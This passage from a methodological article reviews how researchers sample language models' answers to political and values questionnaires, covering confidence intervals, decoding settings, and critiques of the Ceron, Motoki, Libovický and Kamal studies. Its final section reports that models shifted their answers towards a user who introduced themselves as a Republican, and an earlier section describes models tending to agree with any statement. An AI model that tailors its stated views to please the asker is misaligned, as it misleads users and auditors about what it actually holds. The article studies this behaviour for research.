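| Llama-2-7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 | 86 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 | 160 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 | 124 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 | 198 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 | 179 |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 | – |

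Llama-2-70B handled paraphrases as well as the students. Every model did much worse than the students on negations and opposites, where the two 7-billion-parameter models did no better than randomly assigned labels. Swapping the order of the labels lowered performance less, although the effect on Llama-2-7B varied a lot between templates.

The negation test detects an error that more draws would not reveal. A model that tends to agree with any statement might endorse a tax rise in all 30 draws and also endorse the negated statement in all 30. Both results would pass the sampling test with the narrowest possible interval, even though together they show no position on the tax.

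Even the students fell well short of −1, so the test is hard for people too. The opposites can also make consistent views fail the test. For example, someone who wants top earners' taxes to stay as they are will reject both raising and cutting them. The negations don't have this problem, because a person who rejects "taxes should be increased" should accept "taxes should not be increased".

### The political findings that survived

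For the political analysis, Ceron and colleagues kept only the statements on which a model passed every test. The small and medium-sized models had fewer than 30% of the statements left, too few to support strong claims about their political stance.

The two larger models' reliable answers matched left-wing parties most often. GPT-3.5's matched left-wing parties on 33% of all statements, centre parties on 24% and right-wing parties on 13%. For Llama-2-70B the figures were 39%, 29% and 12%. These percentages look low because they are shares of all the statements in each questionnaire, including those a model didn't answer reliably. The highest possible score was therefore the share of statements the model answered reliably, and the left-wing matches came close to it.

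Results by policy area were less uniform. Most models favoured environmental protection, the welfare state and a liberal society, but the medium and large ones also favoured law and order, which right-wing parties usually emphasise. They showed no clear preference on migration or public finances. Ceron and colleagues therefore advise caution about saying a model has a "worldview".

An alternative explanation to rule out is that the models tend to agree with statements regardless of content. The score for each policy area is the number of answers in favour minus the number against, divided by the number of reliable statements in that area. In the dataset, agreeing supports the welfare state in 29 statements and opposes it in 9. The counts are 24 and 8 for environmental protection, 14 and 5 for law and order, and 31 and 13 for a liberal society. A model that agreed with everything would score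 between +0.41 and +0.53 in these areas, the same four that the models appeared to favour. It would score zero on restricting migration, where the statements are balanced, and slightly below zero in the other three areas.

All the models except Llama-2-7B tended to agree. The negation test protects the findings from this tendency, since a model that agreed with everything would have no statements left to analyse. A study that sampled 30 answers to only the original wording could have reported a very similar political profile for a model with no political preferences.

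However, the model is evenly divided on some of the unreliable statements, and that division is a legitimate finding about its stance distribution. Discarding them leaves the statements on which the model is most one-sided, so a summary of only those makes the model look more decided than it is.

### Repeating the procedure with another model

A researcher who wants the stance distribution can keep the repeated draws and drop the pass mark. The researcher first fixes one prompt and one decoding setting, then sends the prompt $n$ times, each time in a new conversation. In a continuing conversation the model conditions on its earlier answers, and 30 answers that echo the first one contain little more information than a single draw. Brookings' *The politics of AI*, a test of ChatGPT from April 2023, used a new chat for every query and also presented each assertion in its opposite form. On a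 locally run model, the random seed has to change between draws, because reusing a seed reproduces the same answer.

The researcher sorts each answer as for, against or neither. The third category includes refusals, balanced replies and answers too unclear to classify, and it stays in the total. Suppose 12 of 30 answers are in favour of a statement, 6 are against and 12 are neither. The share in favour is 40%. Leaving out the 12 answers that take no side gives 67%, which is the share in favour among answers that take a side. Using 18 answers instead of 30 also widens the margin of error from about 18 percentage points to about 22.

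If $k$ of the $n$ draws take a given stance, the estimated share and its standard error are

$$\hat q=\frac{k}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\hat q\,(1-\hat q)}{n}},$$

and an approximate 95% interval is $\hat q\pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. The letter $q$ here has nothing to do with the $p$ in top-p. The margin is widest for an even split, and halving it takes four times as many draws.

| Draws | Margin at 50–50 | Margin at 90–10 | Upper bound for a stance never seen |
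|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 points | ±11 points | 10% |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points | 3% |
| 400 | ±5 points | ±3 points | 0.75% |

The last column needs its own formula. When no draw opposes the statement, $k=0$ and the standard error is zero, as if the researcher knew for certain that the model never opposes it. The bootstrap fails in the same way, because resampling 30 identical answers always gives 30 identical answers. But a stance with probability $r$ can easily be absent from a small sample. The chance that it is absent from all $n$ draws is $(1-r)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $r$ gives

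$$r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

After 30 draws without a single opposing answer, the model might still oppose the statement about one time in ten.

The Wilson interval is a good general replacement for the simple formula when the share is near 0 or 1 or the sample is small. With $z=1.96$, its limits are

$$\frac{\hat q+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

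With this formula, the interval for 0 out of 30 runs from 0 to 11%. For 22 out of 30 it starts just above 55%, so 22 also passes the reliability rule.

For a yes-or-no answer, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as these formulas. It's more useful for quantities without a simple formula, such as a Political Compass score. Resampling 30 answers 1,000 times adds no information about the model, so the margin at an even split is still 18 points.

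### How many draws are enough

The number of sampled answers needed depends on the claim. Thirty are usually enough to identify the side a model favors if it takes that side 80% of the time, but too few to distinguish a 55% share from a 45% share.

Estimating a model's average over a whole questionnaire takes far fewer draws per statement than estimating its stance on one statement, because errors on separate statements partly cancel. With 30 independent draws on each of 239 statements, the average share of "for" answers has a margin of about one percentage point. The same draws can therefore give a precise estimate of the model's average tendency but only a rough estimate of its stance on any single statement. The margin covers only the randomness of the draws, and more repetitions do not reduce error from the wording of the prompt.

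Comparing two decoding settings takes more draws, because both estimates have errors. When the split is near even and each setting gets $n$ draws, the margin on the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{n}},$$

which is 25 points for 30 draws each and 7 points for 400. At temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 can shift a one-token answer by at most 5 points compared with unrestricted sampling. Getting the margin down to 5 points takes nearly 770 draws at each setting, and a study with 30 would almost certainly miss the shift on a single statement. Comparisons with human survey data need a sample-size calculation of their own.

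### Which distribution the draws estimate

As the number of draws grows, the estimated share approaches the share under the decoding setting used, which may differ from the model's own probability. In the earlier four-option example, the model's probability of agreeing was 55%, but top-p at 0.6 reduced it to 46%. Thirty draws at that setting would usually give an interval wide enough to include both figures. Ten thousand draws would give an interval from about 45% to 47%, which is a precise estimate for the truncated distribution but excludes the model's own 55%.

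The $3/n$ bound also applies only to the distribution that the researcher sampled from. If none of 400 one-letter answers at $p=0.9$ opposes a statement, opposition has at most about 0.75% of the probability in the truncated distribution. It could still have up to 10% in the model's original distribution, because top-p sampling at 0.9 can discard that much, and more draws at the same setting would not reveal the discarded answers.

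To study the model's own probabilities, a researcher should sample at $p=1$ and temperature 1, with top-k switched off. These settings are also right for comparing two models, or the same model before and after a stage of training, because the result should not depend on a cut-off. If the provider reveals the probabilities and the answer is a single token, reading them directly is better because it avoids sampling error.

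When answers are one token long, unrestricted draws also let a researcher use the estimated share of each option to calculate roughly what a lower temperature or a smaller $p$ would have produced. The calculation for $p$ is unreliable when a running total of the options' shares is close to $p$, because a small error can then change whether an option is kept or dropped.

The deployed settings are the right choice for measuring what users see, provided the researcher also keeps the provider's instructions and any reasoning step. They are the only option with commercial models that fix temperature and top-p. They also make sense for long written answers, which unrestricted sampling can make incoherent.

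Ceron and colleagues sampled 30 answers per statement from each of six models but did not report the truncation setting. If $p$ was 1, the samples estimate each model's full answer distribution at whatever temperature the researchers used. Otherwise, they estimate a truncated distribution.

### ChatGPT and the Political Compass, 100 times over

Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023), in *More human than human*, collected more answers per statement but used less varied prompts. They gave an OpenAI model the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test 100 times, in a new random order each time, at a temperature of 0.7. They compared no other decoding settings. In the same prompt, they asked for the model's own choice, an average Democrat's and an average Republican's. They scored the answers from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree" and bootstrapped each statement's mean score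 with 1,000 repetitions.

The repetition was necessary because, as Motoki and colleagues note, the model's answers to the same statement often crossed from disagreement to agreement between rounds. On the statement that globalisation should primarily serve humanity rather than corporations, the model's own answers covered the whole scale from 0 to 3, with a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.9. Other statements produced more consistent answers. Nearly all 100 answers were "agree" on the statement that children naturally keep some secrets from their parents.

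Across the 62 statements, the model's own mean scores correlated at 0.96 with those it gave for the average Democrat and at −0.12 with those for the average Republican. In versions of the test for Brazil and the UK, the correlations were 0.97 with a supporter of Lula, the Brazilian left's leader, and 0.98 with a Labour supporter. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT had a significant and systematic left-wing bias. As a check, they had the model write politically neutral questions. Its own answers to these correlated strongly with both partisans' answers, as expected if the gap on the Political Compass came from politics.

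In AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed the study's conclusion. They objected that it had tested text-davinci-003, an older model that ChatGPT did not use, and that its prompt required a fixed format and never produced a refusal. When they put the 62 statements to ChatGPT directly, GPT-4 declined to give an opinion on 52 of them and GPT-3.5 on 33. With a multiple-choice prompt, both answered directly about 80% of the time. A stance distribution without a "neither" category would have hidden this difference.

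Their most damaging point came from Colin Fraser, who had reversed the order in which the prompt asked about the two partisans. When the Republican came first, the model's own answers matched the Republican's most of the time. AI Snake Oil also reports strong evidence from Fraser that when one prompt contained dozens of statements, the model eventually gave the same answer to all of them.

If Fraser is right, 100 rounds could not have exposed the problem, because repeated sampling averages out only what changes between rounds. The researchers shuffled the statements, so the effects of their order tended to cancel, but they put the Democrat before the Republican in every round. The bootstrap then resampled answers that all came from this fixed order, which made the interval look trustworthy even though the mean may have been distorted.

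The study's data also suggest that the surrounding prompt influenced the model's answers. On whether controlling inflation is more important than controlling unemployment, the model's own mean score was 1.72 in the Brazilian version and 1.09 in the British one. The midpoint is 1.5, so the model leaned towards agreement in one version and disagreement in the other. The gap is more than seven times its standard error, which is far too large to be explained by the randomness of 100 draws. The researchers described such differences between versions as slight and took them as another reason to bootstrap, but bootstrapping can't correct for a change in the prompt.

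When a model answers all 62 statements in one prompt, a chance early answer can influence many later ones. To estimate the error of a total such as a Political Compass score, a researcher should therefore resample whole rounds of 62 answers. Resampling the statements separately would treat the answers as independent and make the interval too narrow.

The researchers defended their choice of model by arguing that OpenAI had described ChatGPT as based on the GPT-3.5 series, which included text-davinci-003. The University of East Anglia, where Motoki works, likewise described the research as using "version 3.5". The closest thing to a fuller reply is the team's follow-up on GPT-4. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues, 2025) again found political leanings in ChatGPT's text, and also in its images, but this time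 their strength and direction depended on the theme. This partly answers the complaint about an outdated model, though the conclusion is more qualified than the one from 2023. Fraser's objection concerns the older prompt, so results from a newer model cannot settle it.

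## Greedy decoding against top-p sampling on the World Values Survey

Ceron et al. and Motoki et al. each drew many answers per statement but used only one decoding setting. Libovický gave the same questionnaire to the same models with both greedy decoding and top-p sampling, and compared both sets of answers with those of human respondents. He concluded that greedy decoding underestimates how closely models agree with people. Decoding has a large effect in his data, but part of that effect comes from comparing a single answer with a population average.

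### The experiment

The four models were LLaMA 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All are small and several generations old.

Libovický took his questions from the World Values Survey. He left out those about income, health and personal experience, which he expected the models to refuse. He made others less personal, for example by changing "your life" to "human life". He put the remaining 143 questions to the models in English, German and Czech. The human answers came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. He included Iran and China to check that his measures could detect a large cultural difference.

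Each conversation covered the whole questionnaire, so the model's earlier answers were in its context when it generated the next one. The model replied with only a number in one version of the prompt and wrote a step-by-step justification first in the other (chain-of-thought prompting). Libovický ran both versions with greedy decoding and with top-p sampling at $p=0.9$ and a temperature of 0.7.

### Two measures of distance from people

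The first measure, the mean squared difference, compares averages. Libovický rescaled all answers to run from 0 to 1. If $\bar m_j$ is the model's average answer to question $j$, $\bar h_j$ is the average human answer and there are $J$ questions, then

$$\mathrm{MSD}=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\bar m_j-\bar h_j)^2 .$$

Under greedy decoding there is only one answer per question, so $\bar m_j$ is simply that answer.

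The second measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the full spread of answers. If $M(r)$ is the share of the model's answers that choose option $r$ and $H(r)$ is the share of people who do, the divergence for one question is

$$D(M\,\|\,H)=\sum_r M(r)\,\ln\frac{M(r)}{H(r)} .$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows when the model often gives answers that few people give. Swapping $M$ and $H$ changes the result, and Libovický does not state which comes first. The order shown here is more likely, because the reverse is infinite whenever people chose an option that the model never gave, which happens very often under greedy decoding.

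For scale, the US and the UK differ by 0.009 in mean squared difference and 0.07 in KL divergence. Germany and Iran, the most distant pair, differ by 0.069 and up to 0.44 on the same measures.

### Results against US respondents

The table shows the results for the English questionnaire. Lower values mean closer agreement with Americans.

| Model and prompt | MSD, greedy | MSD, sampled | KL, greedy | KL, sampled |
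|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3, number only | 0.098 | 0.073 | 1.71 | 2.99 |
| LLaMA 3, reasoning first | 0.088 | 0.059 | 1.68 | 1.47 |
| Mistral, number only | 0.094 | 0.041 | 1.80 | 0.77 |
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 | 1.95 | 0.26 |
| EuroLLM, number only | 0.165 | 0.059 | 1.91 | 0.72 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.130 | 0.125 | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5, number only | 0.082 | 0.074 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
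| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 0.199 | 0.062 | 1.60 | 1.13 |

Sampling lowered the mean squared difference in all eight rows, by 0.005 to 0.166. Mistral with reasoning changed the most. Its distance from Americans was four times the gap between the US and Iran under greedy decoding, but sampling brought it about as close to Americans as other Western populations are.

The decoding rule also changed the effect of the prompt. Asking Mistral to reason before answering roughly halved its distance from Americans under sampling and doubled it under greedy decoding. Mistral with reasoning therefore ranked first of the eight combinations under sampling but second to last under greedy decoding.

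Libovický writes that KL divergence is often two to three times higher under sampling than under greedy decoding, but his table shows lower values under sampling in seven of the eight rows. The exception is LLaMA 3 with number-only answers, where the divergence rises from 1.71 to 2.99. It also rises for that combination in German and Czech, and for EuroLLM in German with reasoning, from 0.91 to 1.29.

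The results for other countries also weaken his statement that greedy decoding consistently underestimates agreement, as measured by mean squared difference. Sampling brought Qwen's number-only answers in English closer to those of Americans, but greedy decoding brought them closer to those of Britons (0.068, against 0.075 when sampled). LLaMA 3's number-only answers in German were equally far from those of German respondents under both methods, at 0.079.

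### Comparing one answer with a population

Suppose 40% of people choose 1 on a five-point scale and 15% choose each of the other four options. Their average is 2.5, or 0.375 after rescaling. Suppose a model gives the options exactly the same probabilities. With enough unrestricted draws, the squared difference between the model's average and the population's approaches zero, as does the KL divergence. Greedy decoding always returns 1, which becomes 0 after rescaling. The squared difference is then $0.375^2=0.141$, twice the gap between Germany and Iran, and the KL divergence is $-\ln 0.40=0.92$.

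The gap arises because greedy decoding returns the model's most likely answer, while the measure compares that answer with the average human answer. Even the closest single answer usually differs from that average. If the human average on a four-point scale is 2.5, answering 2 or 3 gives a squared difference of 0.028, larger than that between any two of the four Western countries.

A real person would also score badly on this test. The expected squared difference between a randomly chosen person and their group's average is the variance of the group's answers. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, told Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, to answer 193 questions from the same survey as a member of a particular group. At a temperature of 1, the variance of its sampled answers averaged 0.078, and the human answers varied more. A typical respondent would therefore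 score above roughly 0.08 against their own group. Four of the eight greedy results in the table are between 0.082 and 0.098, so they may be no further from the American average than a typical American is. The other four, from 0.130 to 0.199, are harder to explain this way.

The KL values show the same problem. The greedy results all fall between 1.60 and 1.95, while the sampled ones range from 0.26 to 2.99. If the model's distribution comes first in the formula, a greedy answer's divergence depends only on the share of people who gave that answer, and values of 1.60 to 1.95 mean that about 14% to 20% of people did. Even the most popular answer has a positive divergence unless everyone gives it, as the 0.92 in the example shows.

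Averaging many draws has the opposite weakness, because it can make a model with no opinions look representative. A model that picked at random from the five options in the example would average 0.5 after rescaling. Its squared difference would be 0.016, the same as the gap between the US and Germany, and its KL divergence would be about 0.09. The average of random answers falls near the middle of the scale, as do many human averages, so part of the improvement under sampling could come from scattered answers rather than shared opinions. Libovický's tables have no random baseline to separate the two.

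His conclusion is sound for researchers who use a model to simulate a population, since greedy decoding discards the spread of answers they want to reproduce. But "underestimates" is the wrong word if the aim is to find the model's most likely answer, because greedy decoding returns that answer when it is a single token.

### The effect of p remains unknown

Libovický compared greedy decoding with one sampling setting, in which both $p$ and the temperature differed from their neutral values of 1. The experiment can't separate their effects or show whether $p=0.8$ or $p=1$ would have given different results.

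In the number-only version, where answers are one token long, top-p at 0.9 can shift the expected answer to a question by at most $1-p$, or 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with untruncated sampling at the same temperature and given the same preceding conversation. Top-p has no effect in the five-point example. A temperature of 0.7 raises the share of the most likely answer from 40% to 50%, but reaching 0.9 still takes all five options. The squared difference is 0.004, compared with 0.141 under greedy decoding. The limit doesn't apply to the answers with reasoning, which are many tokens long.

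Two other studies of the World Values Survey changed only the temperature. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, on questions from ten countries or territories. They calculated the effect of temperature directly from the probabilities of the answer options, without random draws or top-p. Lowering the temperature increased the error against human averages for every type of prompt tested because, as in the example, it moves the expected answer towards the most likely option. Raising the temperature spreads the probability out and pulls the expected answer towards the middle of the scale.

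Temperature therefore changes both how varied the answers are and where their average lies. Abels and colleagues separate the two by adding a correction factor. If $p_k$ is the probability of option $k$ and $r_k$ its position on the scale, the new probability is

$$q_k\propto p_k^{1/t}\,e^{\beta r_k},$$

where they choose $\beta$ so that the average stays at its original value. With this correction, they could match the variety of human answers more closely without changing the model's average position. The method needs access to the probabilities.

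Smaller changes in temperature had smaller effects. When Williams and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the distance between the model's answers and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.235 to 0.213 for Phi-3 answering in character. It fell from 0.223 to 0.192 for OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 trained on Reddit posts by particular groups. The share of unusable answers also rose, so they chose 0.9 as a compromise. They did not test greedy decoding.

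The two studies suggest that much of Libovický's effect comes from turning off randomness, and that the same would happen without top-p, but neither varied $p$.

### How many conversations are enough

Libovický also measured how quickly the sampled results settle, using LLaMA 3 and the US data. The mean squared difference came within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 conversations, while the KL divergence took several hundred. Results settled sooner when the model gave reasoning than when it answered with only a number.

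Part of the reason is that both measures are biased upwards in small samples. If the model's answers to a question have variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $n$ independent draws adds $\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared difference, which soon becomes negligible. With the model's distribution first, the KL divergence of a question with $K$ options is too high by approximately

$$\frac{K-1}{2n}.$$

For a ten-point question, this is 0.15 after 30 draws, more than half of Mistral's best result of 0.26. After 300 draws it is 0.015. A study with few draws will therefore make a model's answers look less like people's than they are, even without greedy decoding.

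The usual standard-error formula covers the random error on each question, but not on a whole questionnaire completed in one conversation, because those answers aren't independent. With reasoning, EuroLLM's results under greedy decoding and top-p sampling differ by 0.005. That is no larger than the error remaining after 100 conversations in the LLaMA 3 test, so the difference may not be real.

Only four of the 25 earlier studies in Libovický's review took 100 samples, and none took more. Five named top-p as their sampling method, and for seven others he put a question mark next to the word "sampling". Because many studies left out $p$, the temperature or both, readers often can't tell whether conflicting results come from different models or different decoding.

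### Answers that go together

A model can match the average answer to every question and still combine its answers in ways that people don't. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Mean squared difference and KL divergence compare answers one question at a time, so they don't measure this link.

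Libovický's third measure, the self-correlation distance, compares such links. For every pair of questions $i$ and $j$, he computed the correlation between the answers across people, $R^H_{ij}$, and across a model's conversations, $R^M_{ij}$. The distance combines the differences over all pairs:

$$\lVert R^M-R^H\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\left(R^M_{ij}-R^H_{ij}\right)^2}.$$

Applying the same formula to a single table of correlations gives its norm, which is higher when answers are more strongly linked. Each of the 143 questions has a correlation of 1 with itself, and these correlations alone would give a norm of about 12. Libovický reports norms below 4, so he must have rescaled the results in some way that he doesn't describe. The values can be compared with each other but have no obvious meaning on their own.

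The measure can't be calculated from greedy answers at all. One deterministic conversation has no variation between runs, so there is nothing to correlate.

Under sampling, the distance from US respondents ranged from 1.17 to 2.13 across the eight combinations of model and prompt, compared with 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. Mistral with reasoning, which had the closest averages, had a distance of 1.62. Its norm was 2.80, compared with 1.66 for Americans, so its answers were much more tightly linked than theirs. Conversations that started with the same opinion apparently tended to include the same set of other opinions.

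Libovický describes all the tested models as more rigid than people, but his norms do not fully support this. LLaMA 3 with number-only answers had a norm of 0.90 and Qwen with reasoning had 1.52, both below the American figure. These models linked different questions than people did, or linked them too weakly. He also calls it a paradox that the settings with average answers closest to people's often had the links between questions furthest from people's. Over all languages and countries, LLaMA 3 and Mistral show this pattern, but for EuroLLM and Qwen the two distances tended, weakly, to rise together.

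Putting all the questions in one conversation might have created some of the links, since a model may repeat itself or try to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested this with GPT-5.4 at a temperature of 1. They had the model imitate 2,012 Singaporean respondents, 30 times each, with the questions either all in one prompt or in separate requests. Both methods reproduced average opinions moderately accurately, but both understated the variety of opinion and distorted how opinions fit together, and separate requests did worse. So a shared conversation is probably not the whole explanation.

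Williams and colleagues similarly found that OpinionGPT matched people's answers to individual questions better than Phi-3 answering in character, but was worse at reproducing the correlations between questions. They sampled each question separately, so they had no simulated individuals and computed the correlations from the average answers of ten demographic groups. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the models' correlations and the human ones was only 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for Phi-3.

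Overly strong links between answers also appear outside political surveys. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires as Lithuanian employees, and found the answers too coherent and too similar. A follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), reports a median correlation between questions of 0.36 for language models, compared with 0.22 for the employees.

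At least two earlier studies had examined the links between survey answers, although Libovický writes that, as far as he knows, all earlier work had treated the answers as independent. *Out of One, Many* (2022) compared the associations between pairs of variables in a US election survey with those in GPT-3's simulated answers. In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave models a 57-item questionnaire on personal values in a single session, at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. They found that the links depend on the prompt as well as on the model. With a plain prompt, the answers didn't resemble those of a human population. When the prompt told the model to answer as a person who held a particular value, such as protecting nature, the correlations came close to the human pattern.

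Correlations between answers also depend on temperature, and not always in the same direction as the averages. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared correlations between psychological questionnaires in simulated and human answers. For all three models tested, raising the temperature above the default moved the correlations further from the human ones. A researcher who raises the temperature to get more varied answers to each question may therefore make the correlations between answers less realistic.

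## Studies in which decoding settings barely changed the result

Libovický found that switching from greedy decoding to sampling could cut a model's distance from the average human answers to less than an eighth of what it was. Other researchers changed the temperature or another decoding setting, and their results barely changed. None of them varied $p$, and most looked only at totals or averages over many questions.

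### Eight decoding settings and ten prompts

Kamal and colleagues gave the Political Compass Test to four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters: Gemma 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Mistral. They repeated the study with 8 Values, a similar online quiz that places respondents on four axes, one of which sets equality against markets. For each model they combined ten wordings of the instruction with two temperatures, two values of top-k and two beam counts, giving 80 complete runs of each test.

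The beam count is the number of partial answers kept at each step of beam search, a decoding method that extends each partial answer and keeps those with the highest total probability. With one beam and no sampling, this is greedy decoding. Using more beams brings the output closer to the most probable complete answer, which can take the opposite side from the greedy answer, as an earlier example showed.

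The researchers tested each setting with analysis of variance, which compares the differences between group averages with the variation inside the groups. The resulting F-statistic averages about 1 when a setting has no effect and grows with the size of the effect. The table shows the values for the Political Compass. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance (this p is unrelated to the p in top-p). The prompt column compares ten groups instead of two, so its values are on a slightly different scale.

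| Model and axis | Temperature | Top-k | Beam count | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, social | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 818* |
| Gemma 3, economic | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 102* |
| Llama 3, social | 0.07 | 0.07 | 16* | 1.8 |
| Llama 3, economic | 0.53 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 35* |
| Falcon 3, social | 0.001 | 0.004 | 43* | 1.5 |
| Falcon 3, economic | 0.003 | 0.06 | 84* | 3.4* |
| Mistral, social | 0.001 | 0.001 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
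| Mistral, economic | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.49 | 20* |

These results strongly suggest that temperature and top-k matter little. Across both questionnaires, all 48 F-statistics for the two settings were below 1. Prompt wording, by contrast, had a significant effect on all four economic scores and in 14 of the 16 tests on 8 Values. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same general pattern, both at full precision and in the compressed 4-bit form that the researchers used for the larger models.

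Further training also had much larger effects than temperature. After Kamal and colleagues trained Mistral on summaries of scientific papers unrelated to politics, its average economic score moved by 4.3 points on the 20-point scale. An auditor with a limited budget would learn more from testing ten prompts than ten temperatures.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect small effects. In the earlier four-option example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changed the share of agreement by only 1.5 percentage points. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, changing the temperature barely affects how often it gives that answer.

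Beam count affected more scores in the paper's tables than its text acknowledges. According to the text, beam count mattered only for Falcon on the Political Compass, and no decoding setting mattered on 8 Values. In the tables, Llama 3's social score on the Political Compass also depended on beam count (p = 0.0001). On 8 Values, beam count had a significant effect on all four axes for Falcon (F = 44 to 129) and on one axis each for Llama 3 and Mistral. In total, 9 of the 24 tests of beam count were significant, when chance alone would produce about one.

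The effect on Falcon was also large. Beam count explained 52% of the variance in its economic score over ten prompts and eight decoding settings. With two groups of 40 runs, this share is $F/(F+78)$, or $84/162$. Chat products rarely use beam search, but researchers who run open models can switch it on with one parameter.

### Why the test could miss an effect of temperature

If temperature and top-k had no effect and the test worked as intended, about a third of the F-statistics should have exceeded 1 by chance, so 48 values below 1 are too many. The values were probably so low because of how the researchers set up the test.

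Both temperature groups contained the same ten prompts, so differences between prompts cancel out when the two group averages are compared. But a one-way analysis, which considers one setting at a time, still counts those differences as variation within each group. The stronger the effect of the prompts, the harder it is to detect an effect of temperature.

Suppose that the choice of prompt gives a model's scores a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and that a higher temperature shifts every score by 0.5 points. With 40 runs per temperature, the test statistic is

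$$t=\frac{0.5}{1.5\sqrt{2/40}}\approx 1.5,$$

which is below the significance threshold of about 2. Now compare the two temperatures within each prompt, and suppose that the remaining standard deviation is 0.5 points. Then

$$t=\frac{0.5}{0.5\sqrt{2/40}}\approx 4.5.$$

Both calculations use the same runs and the same shift, but only the second detects the shift. With these invented numbers, the one-way test would usually miss any shift smaller than about 0.7 points.

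A non-significant result also doesn't show that two settings are equivalent. In the first calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from −0.2 to 1.2 points, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a shift of one point. To show that temperature is unimportant, a researcher has to decide what size of shift would matter and then show that every value in the interval is smaller. If that size is one point, the comparison within prompts shows that the shift is real but too small to matter, because its interval runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

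For two of the four models, Falcon and Mistral, the temperature setting may never have been applied. Their F-statistics for temperature and top-k on 8 Values are zero to more than 25 decimal places, so the average scores at the two settings were identical. Random sampling would almost never produce identical averages. In common software for running open models, temperature and top-k have no effect unless the user also switches sampling on, and Kamal and colleagues don't say whether they did.

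Mistral's results on the Political Compass fit the same explanation. On each axis, its F-statistic for temperature equals its F-statistic for top-k. That would happen if the output never depended on either setting and one of the 80 runs was missing, because the missing run would unbalance both comparisons in the same way. The values for Gemma and Llama 3 are small but not zero, so sampling was probably on for those two.

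The paper also leaves out the temperatures and top-k values. If the two temperatures were close together, a small effect would be unsurprising. Top-k can't make much difference to a four-option answer when both values of $k$ are well above four, because the model can then still choose any of the four options.

Finally, the analysis compares average scores, but temperature mainly changes how much the answers vary around the average. A model could give the same answers in every run at one temperature and widely scattered answers at another, with the same average score at both. The difference would matter to a user who asks only once, but this test would not detect it.

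### Asking as a Republican, with and without sampling

Several 2026 studies tested newer models. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) examined whether models adapt their political answers to the person asking. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. Some prompts had no introduction, while others began with "As a conservative Republican" or "As a progressive Democrat".

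When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of the questions. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker claimed to be a Republican. Claiming to be a Democrat changed the answers much less, perhaps because the models were already giving answers that a Democrat would like.

The main experiment used one answer per question at temperature 1. To check whether chance had affected the results, the researchers collected three more answers at the same temperature and one at temperature 0. They measured how far each answer was from Democrats' answers using the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance answers would have to move along the response scale to turn one distribution into the other, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

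The table shows how much further from Democrats the answers were with the Republican introduction than with the Democratic one.

| Model | One run, t = 1 | Average of four runs, t = 1 | One run, t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.131 | 0.128 | 0.135 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.223 | 0.210 | 0.228 |
| GPT-4o | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.108 |
| GPT-5 | 0.227 | 0.220 | 0.203 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.124 | 0.101 | 0.135 |
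| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.155 |
| Mean | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.161 |

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that greedy decoding changed the effect by no more than about 0.02. This is accurate for most of the models, but GPT-5 moved by 0.024 from the single run, and Gemini moved by 0.034 from the average of four runs. Gemini's change is about a third of the size of the effect, though it strengthens the study's conclusion.

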